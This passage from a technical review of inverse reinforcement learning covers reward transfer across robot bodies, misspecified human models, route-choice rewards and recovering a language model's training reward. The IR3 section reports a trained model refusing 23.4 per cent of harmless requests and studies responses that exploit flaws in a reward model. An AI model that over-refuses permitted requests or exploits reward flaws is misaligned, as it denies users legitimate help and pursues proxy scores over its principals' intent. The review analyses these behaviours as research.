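With the state-only reward, the Ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the demonstrator had never used. The copied policy failed to move forwards. The learned reward was thus useful on the new body, but training on it achieved only 41 per cent of the score achieved by training on the true reward. The earlier adversarial method, which evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, also did badly on the original Ant, so its failure here does not show that its reward was specific to the old body.

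Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. In ordinary imitation on the Half-Cheetah, without any change of body, the state-only version scored 892 and the action-dependent version 1,839. One likely reason is that the standard running rewards also penalise effort, which depends on the action.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the requirement that chains of linked states cover the whole environment as too idealised. It also finds the proof that the game reaches an equilibrium unclear, and the method's robustness in large environments doubtful. It replaces the requirement with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix minus the identity matrix, and uses random matrix theory to show that this condition almost always holds when the number of states is very large. But a random matrix is a questionable model of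 a robot, whose next position is always close to its present one. The paper attributes poor transfer to the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithms, not to the framework. It proposes recovering the reward with an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, then retraining with one that also reuses stored experience.

Sapora and colleagues tested their repaired rewards under two kinds of change. In one, the simulator replaced the policy's action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. In the other, they made ten variants of each robot with different limbs and joint ranges. For the Ant, they drew the size of each leg segment at random between 0.05 and 0.11. The algorithm had no access to the altered environments while learning the reward. In both tests, the repaired reward beat behavioural cloning, which deteriorated most when the limbs changed. Adding the evolved shaping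 term raised final scores and sped up learning in both, so here too poor optimisation caused part of the shortfall without it.

### Rewards that ignore the details of the body

A reward defined on a robot's full state can depend on how particular legs move. Gui and Doshi (2025) show this in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, using the Half-Cheetah, whose task was always to run forwards. They learned a reward from a demonstrator whose rear legs did not work. Training on that reward gave a score of 4,867 on the same robot, close to the demonstrator's 5,052, but only 533 on a robot whose front legs did not work. With the disabled legs swapped, the scores were 5,319 and 832.

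Their method, TraIRL, learns from two such robots at once. A neural network called an encoder compresses the state of either robot into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each robot reconstructs the original state from that list. Another network learns to distinguish demonstrators from learners using only the compressed states. The reward is a function of the compressed state, so it must account for both robots' behaviour using the same variables. For the Ant, the compressed state was most sensitive to the torso's forward speed, which also determines most of the true reward.

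Each source robot supplied 50 demonstrations. Gui and Doshi then trained new policies on robots with different injuries, using only the learned reward. The table compares the results with the best of three other methods. One of the three was a multi-environment version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from Kleine Buening and colleagues' work on selecting dynamics.

| Target | Best other method | TraIRL | Demonstrator |
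|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, all legs working | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 2,618 | 3,157 | 3,591 |
| Ant, only leg 0 working | 169 | 152 | 1,655 |

The gains in the first three rows range from 13 to 29 per cent. Every method failed in the last row, where the source robots had legs 0 and 1 or legs 0 and 3 disabled, so neither had ever used the only leg that worked on the target. Adapting the encoder with a single demonstration on the target robot raised TraIRL's score to 1,397. With a single demonstration, a reward learned from two Ants also trained a Half-Cheetah, which has a different set of joints, to a score of 5,379.

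The size of TraIRL's advantage depends heavily on its settings. One setting controls how strongly the encoder compresses the state. At the chosen value of 0.1, TraIRL scored 5,835 on the Half-Cheetah with working legs. At 0.05 and 0.25 it scored about 4,540, barely above the best other method, which ran with its default settings. Another setting limits how sharply the third network's output can vary. Loosening that limit slightly improved scores on the source robots but cut the target score from 5,835 to 3,228. Someone who tuned the method only on the source robots could therefore choose a setting that transfers badly, and could not detect this without the true reward.

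The accompanying theorem does not remove this risk. Gui and Doshi define a learned reward as transferable when the policy it produces on a source robot visits compressed states with frequencies similar to those of the best policy for the target. The experiments measure a policy retrained on the target, which is not part of the definition.

Gui and Doshi also tested transfer to a new task. A robot arm learned a reward from demonstrations of feeding a disabled person, then used it to learn to scratch the person's itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, against −10.1 for the best other method and −1.2 for a demonstrator. All the methods in this comparison also received a bonus for reaching the new goal. Gui and Doshi call this bonus "reward shaping", but it is not potential shaping, because it changes which behaviour is optimal. Without the bonus, TraIRL scored −20.1 and the closest other method −19.6, so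 the learned reward helped only when the new goal was also specified.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses separate encoders for dynamics and goals so that it can recombine them in ways not seen in training. Contrastive training, which makes the representations of matching examples similar and those of other examples different, discourages each encoder from capturing the other's information. If demonstrations show a healthy robot reaching two different targets and an injured robot reaching one of them, the method should be able to construct a reward for the injured robot reaching the other. In continuous control tasks and a simulated robotics testbed, it outperformed earlier methods on combinations absent from training. It still needed a limited amount of supervision from the target task, so the test is less demanding than retraining on a fixed reward with no further help.

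### Rewards written as code

Another way to limit the candidate rewards is to have a language model write them as short Python programs. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a model examples of states from demonstrations and from poor behaviour, and asks for programs that score the demonstrated states higher. An evolutionary search keeps the best programs and shows the model the states they score wrongly, so that it can revise them. On the MuJoCo tasks, the procedure also trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's trajectories to the examples of poor behaviour. It repeats this ten times, so it is likely to catch a program that rewards the wrong thing when a policy exploits it. Recovering a reward took about 2,000 calls to the model per task.

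The table gives average scores over five seeds in the original environments. The reward programs come from Qwen3-Coder-30B, an openly available model, and the two adversarial methods received 200 demonstrations each.

| Task | GRACE | GAIL | Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 | 2,212 |
| Walker | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 | 2,675 |
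| Ant | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 | 6,239 |
| Humanoid | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 | 6,455 |

GRACE clearly outperforms adversarial inverse reinforcement learning only on the Ant, where it scores 41 per cent higher. On Hopper and Walker the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On Humanoid it scores about 9 per cent lower than either adversarial method, possibly because the language model reasons poorly about the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state.

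The results are stronger in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. When one reward had to cover many tasks, policies trained on GRACE's program succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for GAIL and 95 per cent for training on the true reward. The researchers also created a new puzzle about opening a matching door, so that the language model could not have seen it. On that puzzle, the success rate was 35 per cent for GRACE, 20 per cent for GAIL and 79 per cent for the true reward.

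GRACE's programs separated demonstrated from poor states perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks, so the shortfall on the matching door is another case of a reward that classifies well but trains badly. On a puzzle with two doors, the first program was correct but lacked intermediate guidance, so policies trained on it got stuck. They learned the task once the language model revised the program to reward progress along the way.

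People can also check a reward written as code by reading it, which they can't do with a neural network. Someone reading the code for the courier's recovered reward would see at once that it rewarded burning fuel, without having to wait for roadworks to expose the mistake.

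## Evidence from human and language-model behaviour

In the control experiments, the demonstrators were simulated policies whose rewards the researchers knew. Researchers cannot directly observe the reward a real driver is pursuing, so studies of people rely on indirect checks, mainly whether the recovered reward predicts choices that were not used to infer it. With language models, researchers can sometimes check more directly, by training a model on a reward they chose and then trying to recover that reward from the model's answers.

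### How accurate a model of people needs to be

People make systematic mistakes that no behavioural model captures exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much an error in the behavioural model distorts the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

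Their first result is pessimistic and applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. There is always a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every state and under every reward, yet leads the observer to a reward whose error is more than half the maximum. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. These narrow spikes in probability hardly affect the divergence between demonstrator and model, but they account for all of the observer's data. A driver who behaved this way would have a special liking for turning the wheel by 12.3 degrees but not by 12.2 or 12.4, which is unlikely in real drivers.

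The second result rules out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again as it rises further. The expected error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

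$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred parameters, π* is the demonstrator's policy, π̃ is the assumed model, and s ranges over the states the demonstrator visits. The model only has to be accurate in those states and under the true reward.

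In the courier example, the multiplier 2/c depends heavily on the range of θ allowed. Suppose the reward is −θ times the minutes taken, and θ is the only unknown. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is at most 0.36, so the multiplier is at least 5.6. If θ can be as large as 5, the courier almost never takes the slower road, and the multiplier is over 2,000. The model's error must also be small. The courier who believed jams were twice as common as they are satisfies log-concavity, but has a divergence of 1.6 from the assumed model. The observer would infer a θ of about −2.4 instead of 1, and conclude that the courier enjoys delays.

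Hong and colleagues tested the second result on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. On the grids, the unknown was the reward for reaching a distant goal, and a less valuable stopping point lay closer. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the pad. Some demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

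Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified Lunar Lander. The players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the recordings, trained a policy to imitate them and used this clone as the demonstrator. Their assumed model of the demonstrator began as a near-optimal player, and they gradually mixed in more of the clone's behaviour. The error in the learned reward fell as the model came closer to the clone.

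This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Only one number was unknown, and the model improved by moving straight towards the right answer. A psychologist refining a theory of human error cannot do that. The study measured the error in the parameters but did not retrain a policy on the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues explain that some environments greatly magnify small differences between rewards, so performance cannot be bounded without knowing the new agent's environment.

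### Why the worst-case theorems still hold

Skalse and Abate proved that small errors in the assumed behaviour, dynamics or discounting can lead to a badly wrong reward. The bound from Hong and colleagues does not contradict this, partly because it assumes that an observer with the correct model would recover the true reward. The worst cases depend on different rewards explaining the same behaviour, which this assumption rules out. Skalse and Abate allow any function as the reward, so it can include enormous shaping terms that don't show up in behaviour, while a reward with one bounded parameter leaves no room for them.

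The two analyses also measure error differently. In the earlier example, the courier values each minute at a hundredth of the usual amount, so θ is 0.01, and a change of less than one percentage point in behaviour makes the observer infer −0.01. A new courier who optimised this inferred reward exactly would take the wrong road every time. Hong and colleagues would count the error as tiny, because the squared distance between the two values is only 0.0004. Skalse and Abate rescale rewards before comparing them, so they would count the two rewards as opposites.

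In practice, the observer therefore needs good grounds for restricting the reward to a few parameters and for expecting a clear preference. Even then, the bounds are more useful for showing the direction of errors than for certifying a particular model. With two actions, rewards of size up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 for the demonstrator and 0.89 in the model, the bound on the divergence is about 3.6, more than twice the divergence of the courier who misjudged the jams.

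### Route choice on real roads

The largest application of inverse reinforcement learning to people's behaviour is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned a reward for road segments from recorded trips on a network with hundreds of millions of states. According to Rawat and Rust, the data covered 110 million trips and the reward had 360 million parameters. Planning with a probability for every possible route is more robust than finding a single best route, but it takes more computation. Designers can trade robustness against computation by adjusting how far ahead the algorithm plans.

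A road network suits this approach because its dynamics are known and deterministic. The same reward can serve many origins and destinations, and ambiguity in the reward does little harm when only the origin and destination change. If rewards are not discounted, shaping adds the same amount to every route between two places, even if that pair is absent from the data.

Transferring a recovered reward to a new road is harder. Suppose the reward contains a hidden potential that is five minutes higher on the north bank of a river than on the south. Every existing northbound crossing then carries a five-minute bonus. If the city opens a new bridge and the system sets the bridge's reward from its length and speed limit, the bridge won't get that bonus, and the planner will underrate it for northbound trips.

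Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports that its learned policy improved the match rate by 16 to 24 per cent in relative terms. The match rate is the share of anonymised trips whose route exactly matches the one suggested. A rate of 50 per cent, for example, would rise to between 58 and 62 per cent. The gain is large and exact matching is a strict test, but the match rate measures only how well the reward accounts for driving on existing roads.

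In their review of travel studies, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that the Google Maps model uses a "spatial mixture of experts", in which different components handle different areas. One reward serves many trips, but the Google Maps study does not show that preferences learned in one region hold in another. They also point out that a platform partly determines which routes it observes, so these routes may not reveal what drivers in general prefer. They classify the Google Maps study as preprint evidence with a proprietary evaluation. The preprint label is out of date, since the study appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2024.

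A study of taxis in Shanghai tested its predictions on trips to destinations left out of training. Rawat and Rust attribute its success to the predictable road network and to its aim of matching observed trips rather than forecasting how drivers would respond to a change. Tran and colleagues find little evidence so far about transfer between road networks or responses to real interventions, such as tolls.

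### What travel and choice data can identify

Even a perfect record of trips may not show why the driver chose them. Tran and colleagues give the example of a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may dislike the toll, but may also have to drop a child at school by a deadline, have no car available or not know about the road. Congestion caused by other drivers or a gap in the GPS record could also explain the detour. A sufficiently flexible reward can incorporate any of these explanations and still predict the trips well.

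The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the council abolishes the toll, a driver who disliked paying will switch to the road, while one with a school deadline may not. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend recording known restrictions separately from the reward. A closed road should be left out of the list of actions rather than given a large penalty, because a driver in enough of a hurry could still choose it despite the penalty. They also recommend combining GPS traces with surveys, which cover fewer trips but can include questions about commitments and available vehicles.

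Some quantities inferred from behaviour can have a clear meaning. If drivers trade travel time against money, the ratio of the reward's weight on time to its weight on money gives the value they place on an hour. The observer need not know the reward's overall scale, because it cancels in the ratio. This interpretation requires that nothing omitted from the model affects both the drivers' choices and the prices or travel times they face.

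Economists have sometimes tested such models against real interventions. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. One is the study of serialised fiction described earlier. This is a stronger test than predicting more choices under the same conditions, because the model must correctly predict the response to a change. But if the treatment changes only a known payoff, such as a price, the test cannot distinguish between the rewards that fit the original behaviour.

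Sometimes the reward is obvious, and an observer can use behaviour to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game, then used their choice of serve direction to infer what they believed about their chances. The researchers concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal serving. An observer who assumed the beliefs were accurate would have attributed the serving to a different reward, as with the courier who misjudged the jams.

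### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. These dynamics are known, involve no chance and are the same for every model. They become uncertain only when something outside the model responds, such as a user or a software tool.

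For plain text, then, the dynamics do not change, so transfer means that the reward still works for new prompts and tasks. Fixed dynamics also simplify the ambiguity in the reward. If the potential is zero once a response ends and later tokens are not discounted, shaping adds the same constant to the total reward of every response to a given prompt, so it cannot change the best answer. But behaviour on one set of prompts does not directly constrain the rewards for others, so any success on new prompts depends on how the reward network generalises.

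### Recovering a known reward from a trained model

The most thorough attempt so far to recover a language model's reward comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores a language model's responses. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting point, called the baseline. If this training reaches its optimum, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

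$$R(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + f(x)$$

where π_E is the trained model, π₀ is the baseline, β is the weight on the penalty and f(x) is the constant for each prompt. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 20 to 60 per cent and lowers that of another from 20 to 10 per cent. With β = 1, the reward of the first answer is then higher by log 6, or about 1.8.

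In principle, one could calculate these ratios from the models' probabilities. Beigi and colleagues assume that the observer can only collect responses, so they estimate the ratios by a guessing game. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and a separate reward network has to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives response i a score R_i and picks it with probability

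$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(R_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(R_j)}$$

The scores that give the best guesses are the log-ratios above, up to a constant for each prompt. β drops out, so the method recovers the reward only up to scale. The algorithm used 50,000 pairs of responses. The researchers repeated the procedure with five publicly available reward models as the demonstrator's own reward.

The recovered and original rewards ranked responses similarly. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89 throughout. When comparing two responses, both rewards scored the same one higher in 84 to 88 per cent of cases.

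The control experiments showed that a reward can separate good behaviour from bad and still train a poor policy. Beigi and colleagues therefore retrained the baseline on the recovered reward, with the same settings used to train the original model. The table gives the average score under the known reward and how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy's answers to the original model's.

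| Policy | Score under the known reward | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2 |
| Imitation of the original's answers | 3.78 | 38.5 |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 49.6 |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50.0 |

Retraining recovered 94 per cent of the original's improvement over the baseline, slightly less than the 96 to 99 per cent reported in the text. Imitation recovered only 68 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy to favour the original's answers over the baseline's without learning a separate reward, did better than retraining.

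### Whether matching behaviour shows that the reward was recovered

If the retrained policy gave every possible response exactly the same probability as the original, and both had fully optimised their rewards with the same baseline and penalty, then by the formula above the two rewards would differ only by a constant for each prompt. But a close match on average gives little information about rare responses.

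Suppose the baseline gives a certain bizarre response once in a million times, and the response's true reward is no higher than that of ordinary answers. If the recovered reward overrates this response by 3, a policy retrained with β = 1 will produce it about 20 times in a million. No practical comparison of behaviour would detect this. But if someone reuses the reward with a weaker penalty, say β = 0.2, the retrained policy will give the bizarre response 77 per cent of the time. Like the local search on the four-leaf tree, the penalty keeps the learner away from places where the reward may be wrong.

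Beigi and colleagues did not test a much weaker penalty or an unfamiliar task. Their comparison of the two rewards is better evidence of recovery than the retrained policy's score, because the comparison does not depend on how the policy behaves. But it too covers only the kinds of responses they sampled. They say they need only a reward that "faithfully explains" how training changed the model, not the exact original.

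They wanted to find flaws in the original reward, which a good reconstruction should reproduce. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the reward network's internal activity into features, and looked for features that were unusually active in responses known to exploit a flaw. One trained model refused 23.4 per cent of harmless requests. Further training that penalised the suspect features reduced this to 8.2 per cent, while the model still refused about nine in ten harmful requests. The recovered reward therefore contained useful information about what had gone wrong. However, the method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of a flaw, so it is less suited to finding flaws that nobody suspects.

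### Other attempts with language models

An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. It trained small models to avoid toxic language and then tried to recover the reward. In a simple test, the models completed sentences of the form "The … is …" with an adjective. The recovered reward had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.75, but a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true reward. Ties may partly explain the low correlation, because the true reward mostly just separated toxic adjectives from the rest. Adding more non-toxic examples made both precision and ranking worse.

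The main experiments used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards agreed with human toxicity labels 84 and 89 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original reward model did. New models trained on the recovered rewards did at least as well as the originals on toxicity tests. These results are good for reducing toxic text, but beating the original reward is a reason to doubt that the method recovered what the original model was optimising, because a faithful copy would have repeated the original reward's mistakes.

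The improvement may come from how Joselowitz and colleagues chose the training examples. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before training. Because the data were already sorted by toxicity, a reward that detects toxicity would fit them whatever else the original reward had encouraged. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic test, described earlier, had a similar weakness, since its baseline answers showed which word was bad.

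*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples, is equivalent under standard assumptions to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward for each token. The log-probability reward from the proofs about one environment is the natural candidate, but it favours short answers, because a log-probability is never positive and so an extra token can never raise the total. The paper therefore subtracts the log-probability that an earlier checkpoint of the same model gave the token. This subtraction can change which answer scores highest, so it is more than potential shaping. The new reward favours answers that became more likely during fine-tuning, which may not be the ones the writers of the examples would have liked best.

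Outsiders usually do not know the training reward of a commercial model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a psychological model of a speaker who balances being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both. They gave language models scenes such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star, with eight possible replies ranging from blunt to evasive. They then estimated the weight on each aim from the replies.

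The fitted weights predicted held-out replies with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and prompting the language models with specific goals gave a more convincing test. When the prompt asked for informative or kind replies, the estimated weights moved in the expected direction, and they moved further than they did for people given the same goals. The method thus detects changes in the goals it already includes. If a language model chose its replies for some other reason, such as a habit of picking mild words, the method would still represent that habit as some mixture of the three goals.
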